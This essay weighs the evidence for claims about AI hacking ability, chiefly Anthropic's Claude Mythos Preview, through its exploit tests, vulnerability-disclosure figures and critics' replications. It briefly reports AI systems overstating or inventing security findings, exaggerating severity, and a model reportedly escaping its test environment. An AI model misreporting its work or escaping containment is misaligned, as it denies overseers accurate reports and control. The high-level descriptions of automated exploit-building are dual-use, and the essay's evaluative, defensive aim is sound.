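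Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has responded to the related charge that such warnings have turned the public against AI. He blamed a much older distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, and said that a cheerful marketing campaign would not fix it, in remarks reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2026). Amodei has an obvious interest in that answer. The exchange is also a reminder that frightening the public can hurt a company.

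Newsrooms gain readers from alarm, sometimes directly. In its March article on the "looming cyber nightmare", Axios twice invited chief executives to sign up for a new newsletter by Jim VandeHei, whose sources had supplied the warning. Few people will remember if officials warn the banks and nothing happens, but if officials stay silent and an attack succeeds, they will have to tell an inquiry what they knew. They will therefore tend to call a meeting even when they think an attack is unlikely, which is another reason not to read too much into one. Law firms and security companies can sell advice to worried people, and professional sceptics can sell reassurance.

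Knowing the motives of the people in the chain can help a reader guess where to look for distortion, but not whom to believe, since everyone in it has a motive. A company selling a product is more likely to overstate what the model can do than to invent the model, and an anonymous employee who wants to stop a release is more likely to pass on the worst test result than a typical one.

People who follow the coverage closely disagree about which way it errs. Some say it is too friendly to the industry. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), for example, repeated Anthropic's figures and praised the restricted release as a "public-spirited process". Others say journalists and the public underplay the danger. In *AI #162*, Zvi Mowshowitz described some people as being in "extremely deep denial" and others as slow to change their minds.

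The two complaints are compatible, because a reporter can repeat a company's claims without considering what would follow if they were true. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that fears of AI that attacks by itself are understandable but misplaced, and that the urgent problem is AI making ordinary attacks faster and cheaper. It cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which counted 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI in 2025 than in 2024. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so its figure also needs to be traced to its source.

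## Separating the claims and checking the evidence for each

The source of an alarm usually contains several claims, and good evidence for one may not support the others. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends comparing what a developer claims with what it tested. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning.

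An alarm about a new model typically combines five claims: a measured result, the extension of that result to real conditions, an advantage over existing tools, a forecast of harm, and a reason for withholding the model. Anthropic made all five about Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), is named after the programme that gives chosen organisations access to the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, gives the technical details. Both documents distinguish a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, from an exploit, a working means of using it.

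| Claim | Anthropic's words | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Mythos "developed working exploits 181 times" in a test on Firefox | The test's design, the number of attempts, a repeat by someone else |
| Real conditions | It can exploit flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser" | Attacks that work on current software with its defences on, confirmed by the makers |
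| Advantage over existing tools | AI models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" | The same task and budget for the model, older models, ordinary tools and people |
| Forecast of harm | The fallout "could be severe" | How soon others will have the ability, what they would do with it, how fast defenders can respond |
| Reason for withholding | Safeguards must "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" | Tests of the safeguards, and the developer's later conduct |

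### The evidence on 7 April

In the Firefox test, Anthropic asked Mythos to write working exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times.

Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper article about the sceptics, gives the success rate as 72.4%, which fits 181 successes in 250 attempts. Citing a critical security blog, it adds that the rate falls to about 4% without two outlier flaws, as Anthropic's own system card acknowledges. Mythos was therefore very reliable at exploiting two flaws and poor at exploiting the rest. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, so the result isn't trivial, but 72.4% is not the model's chance of exploiting a flaw picked at random.

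The test also left out one of the browser's main defences. Carlini and colleagues state in a footnote that the target imitated part of Firefox without its sandbox, the barrier between a hostile web page and the rest of the computer. (This sandbox is separate from the test environment that Mythos reportedly escaped.) Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, concluded that Anthropic had shown a proof of concept and not an immediate threat. He was right about this test, but Anthropic also claimed exploits against systems with all their defences on, including one that chained four browser flaws to escape the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. Those flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and outsiders could not check the exploit.

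The most serious new attack that Anthropic could describe was on FreeBSD, an operating system for servers. FreeBSD's file-sharing program accepted up to 400 bytes of login data but copied it into a space with room for 96. An attacker could use the excess to overwrite neighbouring memory and take over the machine without an account. Mythos found this 17-year-old flaw, worked out how to get the information needed to reach it, and split the attack across six messages because it was too long for one. No person helped after the initial request. An independent company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so the main novelty was that Mythos did it alone.

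The other published cases were more limited. In OpenBSD, a system known for its security, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely but not control it. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg as hard to exploit and not critical. They also report that Linux's layered defences prevented any successful remote attack, despite several thousand scans. Mythos did write nearly a dozen exploits that give complete control of a Linux machine to someone who can already run programs on it. The two Linux exploits that Anthropic explained in full used flaws that others had found and fixed more than a year earlier. Both exploits needed a permission that most well-defended machines disable.

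Anthropic's claim about *every* major system and browser may well have been true. But on 7 April the public evidence was a few cases, most less alarming than the claim, and Anthropic's word for the rest.

The number of flaws was also less certain than it sounded. Anthropic's announcement stated as fact that Mythos had "already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", but the technical post it published the same day gave a conditional estimate. Contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. If that held for the remaining findings, Carlini and colleagues wrote, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

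Tom's Hardware objected that the "thousands" rested on just 198 manual reviews. The real problem is that Anthropic sent reviewers the reports that looked most severe, so the 89% agreement on severity may not carry over to the others. If it had chosen the 198 at random, the margin of error would be only about four percentage points. Agreement on severity also doesn't show how many reports were wrong.

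Anthropic's best evidence of an advantage is a comparison of Mythos with earlier models. Anthropic ran several models on about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos reached level five on ten targets, meaning it gained complete control over what the program does next.

In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from ExploitBench, a test built by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. Mythos achieved full code execution with 21 of 41 known flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard achieved it, with two flaws. Anthropic ran its own models, and the test's creators verified the results.

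These comparisons are evidence of a large improvement in building exploits. The improvement in finding flaws was smaller. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without access to Mythos to use Opus 4.6, which they called "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities". Much of the argument over whether Mythos was new comes from one side thinking of finding flaws and the other of building exploits.

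Critics also questioned the cost. Ta Nea reported that Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who helped stop the 2017 WannaCry attack, objected that Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 to find one flaw in OpenBSD. That sum paid for a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Anthropic did not provide what similar findings would have cost with human auditors or older tools, which one would need to know to judge whether $20,000 is expensive.

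Anthropic predicted that the ability would soon spread and warned that the results could be severe. Cheng and colleagues later expected models at Mythos's level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months of 22 May. Anyone can check that prediction, but almost any outcome would be compatible with "could be severe". The severity depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from such models. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more in the long run but feared a difficult transition. Hutchins thinks defenders already have the advantage because they can spend far more on AI than criminals can. Test scores won't settle which side gains more, because that depends on budgets, how quickly people install patches, and what attackers choose to do.

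Cheng and colleagues named the model's ability to build exploits as one of the main motives for withholding it, and Anthropic said it needed better safeguards first. That reason could be sincere even if the forecast proves wrong. It could also be incomplete, since the leaked draft had described Mythos as expensive to run, which would discourage a general release of even a harmless model.

### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

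With Mythos, Anthropic claimed to have observed the dangerous ability. In a precautionary classification, the developer has only failed to rule the ability out.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its safety framework. At that level, a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do that and was acting out of caution. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" capability in cybersecurity. Again it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

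A developer can say it "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous whether the chance is 5% or 60%. The phrase describes the limits of the developer's tests. Those limits often appear because models pass nearly every test, so their scores no longer show how far their ability extends. Carlini and colleagues had this problem with Mythos, which is partly why they had it look for unknown flaws in real software. A developer that cannot rule out danger has good reason to be cautious, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a biological attack.

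The uncertainty tends to disappear in retelling. "OpenAI cannot rule out that the model is High" becomes "OpenAI is treating the model as High", which is still accurate, and then "the model is High", which is not. On the day GPT-5.3-Codex launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this last change himself when he posted that it was the company's first model that "hits" the High level for cybersecurity. Someone who saw only his post would have thought that tests had shown the model was High, when OpenAI had only been unable to rule it out. They might also not have realized that OpenAI can release a High model with extra safeguards, as it did with both of these.

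A developer that claims to have observed an ability in a model should be able to demonstrate it. When a developer classifies a model as potentially dangerous as a precaution, it is more useful to ask which tests were inconclusive and what result would have ruled out the danger. If no result could have, readers learn almost nothing about the model from the classification.

### Why the evidence comes late

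People who find software flaws normally follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker privately and publishing the details later, so that attackers cannot use them before a fix exists. Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the usual timing as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. On 7 April over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so it could not responsibly have published most of its evidence, whatever its quality.

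The wait will become shorter for flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Flaws reported earlier keep the 90-day deadline.

Some of the silence came from Anthropic's terms rather than from unpatched flaws. Until May, those terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic then allowed them to share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure. OpenAI had placed similar limits on its GPT-2 partners. In both cases, the people best placed to check the claim needed the developer's permission to discuss it.

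Anthropic tried to fill the gap with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, or feasibly construct a second file with the same string. Anthropic published the hashes of reports it was keeping secret and promised to publish the reports later. Anyone can then run the procedure on the published report and compare the strings. A match proves that Anthropic had exactly that report when it published the hash.

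It proves very little else. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind the hashes could be empty. Even after a file is published, a matching hash does not show that the flaw was real, new or serious, or that the model found it without help. A dishonest company could also publish a thousand hashes and reveal only the ten files that turned out well. Anthropic addresses that suspicion with a public ledger. It says it never removes a hash from the ledger, and it marks the findings it withdraws.

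Anthropic (2026) warns on its disclosure dashboard that the "date committed" beside each hash comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash. The relevant date is the day the hash first appeared in public, which an archived copy of the page can establish.

### The Glasswing figures from April to November

Anthropic promised in April to report publicly within 90 days. It published its first figures after 45 days, together with the dashboard, and has updated them since. The critical blog that Ta Nea quotes had complained that the whole story rested on a promise that was not due for another twelve weeks.

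| | 22 May | September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people checked | 1,752 (all rated high or critical by the model) | – | 6,376 |
| Share of those found valid | 90.6% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | – | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Patched | 97 | 421 (dashboard), 202 (ledger) | 629 |

Several of these terms mean less than they seem to. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that the model produces before anyone checks it, so a headline about 37,966 vulnerabilities would be wrong. The November figures also include findings from other Claude models. Anthropic calls the flaws in the fourth row "disclosed", which means that it has told the maintainers, not that it has told the public. Coopersmith (2026) pointed this out to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability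 disclosure dashboard*.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the true-positive rate counts a real flaw as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because no attacker could normally reach the faulty code. A rate of 94% therefore does not mean that 94% of the checked findings were new and worth fixing.

The May figures provided the first decent support for April's "thousands". Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and estimated nearly 3,900 severe flaws in open-source code. This was still an extrapolation, but from a much larger sample than April's. In April Anthropic had claimed more than it could show, but by the firms' standards the claim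 was probably right.

By November, unchecked reports had become a bigger weakness in the evidence. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reported flaws directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. It also lowered three of its totals between October and November, after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but anyone who quoted the October totals was counting some flaws twice.

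### How well the objections hold up

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objected that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates or comparison with existing automated tools. In remarks the AI Now Institute reproduces, she added that withholding the model even from independent evaluators made it harder for experts to validate the claims.

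She was largely right about error rates in April. Anthropic reported no false positives among memory errors in FFmpeg, where a standard tool confirms each crash automatically. But it acknowledged it had no comparable check for logic errors, in which a program runs smoothly but does something it shouldn't, such as letting a stranger log in. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, reports that Anthropic's system card contains neither a count of new flaws nor a false-positive rate.

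The later figures only partly address her point, because they don't measure the error rate across everything the model produces. Before any person sees a report, another copy of Mythos reviews it and screens out trivial findings, and Anthropic prioritizes the most severe of those that remain. This matters because, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, researchers have found that when similar models catch nearly every real flaw, they also report plausible flaws in correct code. Skilled people still need to sort the output of a model like that. False reports might matter less to attackers than to defenders, though, since attackers can try an exploit and see whether it works.

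Anthropic's May updates and its dashboard still don't include a comparison of Mythos with ordinary tools. Anthropic said that automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. That is only one example, and a proper comparison would also count the flaws that ordinary tools catch and Mythos misses.

It is just as unclear how much human work went into the results. The $20,000 for OpenBSD appears to cover running the model but not checking what it found. The researchers say that for at least some of the browser exploits, Mythos built the first stage alone and they then "worked with" it to make the attack more severe. None of this disproves the claims, but a criminal who bought access to the model would not have help from Anthropic's staff.

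Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, put the complaint more bluntly on 8 June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He wrote that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details amounted to saying "trust us".

The small number of patches is a poor reason to doubt the reports. Maintainers, who are often unpaid volunteers, need time to write fixes, so the number of patches shows how fast they work rather than how accurate the reports are. Anthropic said in May that most reports were still within the 90-day window, that it was probably missing some fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The share of reported flaws with a patch has since risen from 6% to 12%.

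Schneier's point about trust is much harder to answer. Coordinated disclosure justifies hiding the details of an unpatched flaw, but Anthropic could still publish the number of reports that maintainers rejected, or let an outside body check a random sample of the candidates. But Schneier also declared it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. As one of his readers replied, he could hardly know that without the data he said was missing, and tests by outsiders are a better basis for that argument.

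In June, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined the ledger in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity found only 27 fixed flaws listed, although Anthropic had announced 88 with public advisories. Ten entries had passed the 90-day deadline without details. Anthropic did not substantially update the ledger until late August.

Garrity's second count, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), followed that update. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger. Anthropic had marked 202 of these as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Garrity questioned the true-positive rate of 91.4% because withdrawals outnumbered fixes.

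That comparison doesn't support his doubt. Withdrawals were 9% of the ledger, so even if all of them were false findings, 91% would remain. Many were probably not false findings, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it duplicates a known issue or when an edit to the report produces a new hash.

The withdrawals do not confirm the rate either. The 91.4% describes findings that outside firms had reviewed, and those that failed the review would not normally enter the ledger. Any false finding that Anthropic withdrew from the ledger would therefore be an error that the review had missed. Testing the rate would require knowing how many of the reports approved by the firms maintainers later rejected, and the dashboard's headline counts do not include this. Garrity also cites the maintainer of the program curl, who confirmed only one of the five vulnerabilities Mythos had reported. That is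 a useful warning, but five findings are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands.

Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is much stronger. The model rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Anthropic replies that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model lacks. That is a fair explanation of the gap, but it doesn't make the model's ratings more useful. Maintainers know how people use their software, and Anthropic's own policy is generally to defer to them when they disagree about severity.

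The dashboard shows much closer agreement between the model and the outside firms, 88%, but only for reviewed findings that reached the ledger. Anthropic reports the most severe flaws first, so this figure probably leaves out many findings that the firms had downgraded. When Anthropic counted every reviewed finding in May, reviewers had confirmed the model's high or critical rating for only 62.4% of them.

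When people complain that evidence is arriving slowly, Anthropic generally replies that human checking sets the pace. Its figures mostly support this, though by November confirmed findings were also waiting to be reported. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent on only 1,862 reports after such a review. Some of the rest were duplicates or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it has lacked the capacity to report. Companies that fix their own code move faster. Anthropic says its customers used another model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

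Public records kept by other organisations offer a rough check that does not depend on Anthropic's ledger. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined a rise in severe flaws published by 21 major software companies and projects. It thinks some of the increase almost certainly happened because flaws became easier to find, but warns that there may be other causes. The count also leaves out unpublished flaws, which currently include most of the Glasswing findings.

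### Two disputed claims from November 2025

Critics had already said that two other claims about AI and hacking lacked evidence, and the two cases turned out differently. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. It said that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

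Security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are the internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders search their own networks for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders could not confirm who was responsible or check the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic also had to correct its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

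Still, Anthropic was describing activity on its own service, for which it had records. It also disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, an admission unlikely to appear in an advertisement. The critics showed that the report was hard to verify but did not show that it was false.

The other claim, that AI was behind about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks, came from a working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Many other people track ransomware groups, so experts could compare the paper with what they already knew. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the paper described almost every major group as using AI but gave no evidence for this. The paper dated from April, so the 80% figure had been available to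 quote for about six months when MIT took the paper down around the start of November.

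## Weighing outside tests, including the critics' own

Outsiders began publishing their own tests within days of the Mythos announcement. Some had access to the model. Others did not, and tested cheaper models on the flaws Anthropic had described. An outsider's test can mislead as badly as a company's blog post, so it helps to ask the same questions about each. Who ran it? What hints, source code, access and budget did the model have? What did the testers compare it with, and what did they count as success? Who gains from the result?

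### A simulated break-in

The most neutral tester was probably the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell, though it relies on developers for early access to their models. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, Mythos became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

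The imitation network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI started the model inside the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would get through good defences. The lack of defenders may matter a good deal to the score, because in a guarded network any of the seven failed attempts might have alerted someone before a later one succeeded.

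In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally able models would differ by three or more successes roughly a quarter of the time, so this gap is weak evidence on its own. The result from a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, is more convincing. The newer Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever finished it.

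The two versions caused some confusion. The Decoder's headline, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, was accurate about the version that AISI tested first. But according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, this was an early internal version, and Anthropic's partners had received the stronger one on 7 April. Sceptics who wrote that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were often right about the early version, which the partners weren't using.

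### Building exploits and finding flaws

ExploitBench, the test on which Mythos gained full code execution with 21 of 41 flaws, measures only how well a model builds exploits. The testers describe a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome, and score the model's progress towards control out of 16. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives average scores of 9.90 for Mythos and 5.51 for GPT-5.5 when people supplied occasional hints. Without hints, Mythos fell only to 9.55, while GPT-5.5 fell to 4.30. Mythos cost far more to run than GPT-5.5.

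David Brumley, one of the test's creators, is an executive at Bugcrowd, and Anthropic was among the first to engage with the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. Neither fact gives him an obvious reason to prefer Mythos to GPT-5.5.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Anthropic invited the security company XBOW to try Mythos early. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, called it a "major advance" and substantially better than earlier models at finding possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code. But SecurityWeek reported that when XBOW allowed for running costs, Mythos was not the best model on the company's benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 was better at finding web flaws on a fixed budget. XBOW also found that Mythos tended to exaggerate how much its findings mattered in practice, which fits Garrity's later count of severity ratings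 that maintainers had lowered.

Anthropic's May update quoted XBOW on the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision", measured token for token. A token is a fragment of text, and developers charge by the token. The praise is compatible with the cost results, since a model can make few false reports and still be poor value. But a reader who saw only the quotation would not have known that a rival might be better value.

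The same update contains the most impressive figure for finding flaws. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla knows its own code and had to fix every flaw it accepted, so it had little reason to inflate the count. The increase is more striking because Opus 4.6 had already found some of the flaws before Mythos searched. However, the comparison doesn't control for effort. If Mozilla ran Mythos for longer or over more of the code, some of the extra flaws came from the larger search, and the two totals aren't enough to tell how many.

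Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also had access, did put other leading models through the same process as Mythos. The other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but tended to stop after describing them, whereas Mythos combined minor flaws into a working attack. As Anthropic's partner, Cloudflare had no commercial reason to play down Mythos's lead in finding flaws, so its admission about the shared bugs deserves some weight.

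In June, Epoch AI drew the same distinction between building exploits and finding flaws. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI could not tell how far Mythos had advanced in finding flaws, because Project Glasswing had brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

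### The same two flaws, with more help and less

The best-known evidence against Anthropic came from a test that did not use Mythos. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, the 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, and gave the relevant code to eight cheap models. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, identified the FreeBSD flaw. One model recovered the OpenBSD flaw in full, and another recovered part of it.

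Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, had given the models a lot of help. He gave each one only the faulty function, a short self-contained piece of a program, whereas the real task is to search an operating system with thousands of files. For OpenBSD, he also suggested what behaviour to consider. He acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve unaided.

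On 9 April, prompted by a reader, he also tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Three of them still reported a vulnerability in all three runs, and only one was right every time. If a model reports a vulnerability in both the broken and the repaired code, its report on the broken code is weak evidence that it found the actual flaw.

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, gave its models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each on the whole file that contained each flaw. By Semgrep's marking, no model correctly found either flaw. The models did better when Semgrep narrowed the search to the faulty function.

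| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function, with context and hints | Identified by 8 of 8 models | Fully recovered by 1 of 8, partly by another |
| Semgrep | The faulty function | Identified by three leading models in all 8 runs | Complete answer in 2 of 8 runs at best |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No complete answer | No complete answer |

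Some of the disagreement also comes from the two companies marking their tests differently. On FreeBSD, Semgrep gave full marks only for answers that included a particular detail about the size of the error, and no model earned them even when given the right function. In the whole-file test, GPT-5.4 twice named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the mechanism, which Fort might well have counted as a success.

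Some of the difference in results also comes from the tools a model is given. Vidoc, another security company, gave Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a program that lets a model work through code step by step. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in 3 of 3 runs and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. In Semgrep's earlier test, Opus 4.6 had missed the same flaw in all eight attempts.

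Fort, in *System Over Model*, answered the objection about hints by building a simple scanner that passes every file in a project to a cheap model. Five of six models found the FreeBSD flaw in at least two of three runs on the file that contained it. A scan of FreeBSD's entire kernel, the core of the operating system, left hundreds of reports after automatic filtering. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked reports and found several real, unfixed bugs, and a maintainer confirmed at least one of them. All the work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100. Fort did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD showcase flaw, and he expected the scanner to miss many of the flaws that AISLE had previously found in other software.

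The security blogger clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, then ran Fort's scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the famous flaw, but repeated tests showed that this single run was badly misleading. One model found the flaw in all 17 repeated scans of the relevant file. The other had found it in the first run but failed to confirm it, and on repeated checks it confirmed it in 11 of 14 tries. False reports were a more lasting problem. Of 30 findings that one model had marked valid, only one was a real defect, and it was not the famous flaw. An extra filtering step reduced the 30 to five.

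These later tests support Fort better than his original test did. Cheap models can find at least the easier of the two flaws without anyone pointing to it, as long as someone sifts the results. But neither Fort nor clearbluejar had the models build a working exploit, and Fort wrote that Mythos probably did stand apart in devising new ways to deliver an attack.

### How the critics' results grew in the retelling

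Much of the coverage claimed more than Fort had. His own summary encouraged this by saying that eight models had "detected Mythos's flagship FreeBSD exploit", when they had recognised the flaw and discussed how someone might exploit it.

The full headline of The Decoder's article said that the Mythos myth "crumbles as small open models hunt the same cybersecurity bugs". But the models did no hunting in Fort's first test because he supplied the code, as the article itself explained. The article's opening also presented Vidoc's study as evidence about small open models, although Vidoc had used two leading commercial models. The title of Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* is stronger than its summary, which claims that public models can reproduce such findings "or at least get meaningful traction" on them.

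Nearly every company in this argument had something to sell. Fort's conclusion that the surrounding system matters more than the model is also an argument for buying AISLE's system. *You Don’t Need Mythos. You Need a System* (2026), from the security firm Xint, makes the same pitch in its title. Semgrep recommended its own product to organisations that could not get Mythos, and clearbluejar sells a course on building such scanners. On the other side, Anthropic sells the model, while XBOW and Cloudflare had early access that they presumably wanted to keep.

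These interests do not predict the results very well. Semgrep's April test supported Anthropic, and Cloudflare's remarks partly supported the sceptics. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 at finding known examples of one kind of web flaw, in which a site fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. Semgrep disclosed that it had scored Mythos by a different method from the others, and that Mythos had been looking for many kinds of flaw at once. The ranking is therefore poor evidence about the model.

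### Marcus's three reasons

The day after the announcement, Marcus gave three reasons for thinking it was overblown: Anthropic had tested the Firefox exploits with the sandbox off, open models could already do much of the same work, and Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. He wrote before most of these tests existed, so the results are a fair check on his judgment.

ExploitBench partly addresses the point about the sandbox. According to Epoch AI, it uses the standard release of V8 with the usual protections on, including a sandbox inside the engine. But a successful exploit would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox, which was missing from Anthropic's Firefox test. AISI's test networks had no active defences. Marcus's doubt about well-protected targets therefore still stands.

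He described open models more carefully than many who repeated the argument, writing that they could do "a fair amount of what Mythos can do, in a simplified preparation". That fairly described Fort's test, and Fort's scanner later strengthened the claim about finding flaws. The claim doesn't extend to building exploits, which only Mythos and GPT-5.5 managed in full on ExploitBench.

The third reason has turned out to be the weakest. Newport made a similar case using CyberGym, a benchmark on which Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He called the gain "solid incremental progress". CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program after reading a description of the flaw. Epoch AI considers it essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. The gap was much wider on newer tests that required a full exploit. Seven months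 ahead of trend is a large jump for one model, but the old trend would have reached the same level by about the end of the year. Marcus was right that Mythos was not "off-the-chart", but "incrementally better" understated the improvement.

His conclusion was less dismissive than his title. He felt that "we were played", but he also took the demonstration as proof that "we need to get our regulatory and technical house in order".

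### curl in May and November

curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, gave the sceptics their best real-world example. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. The access never arrived, so someone who already had it scanned the code for him. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, tells what happened when the report came on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of checking, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour already in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

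Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found better or more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had. He acknowledged that those tools had already found the easy flaws, leading to between two and three hundred fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and added that Mythos might be much better on other projects.

Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier models had already found everything in curl that Mythos could find. That may be true, but within weeks curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting its next release, a record for the project. Some may have entered the code after the scan, and Stenberg suspected that the scan had reported only high-confidence findings. Even so, the scan probably missed flaws that other people found soon afterwards. This is evidence against the claim that Mythos is unrivalled at finding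 flaws, or at least a reason not to rely on one scan.

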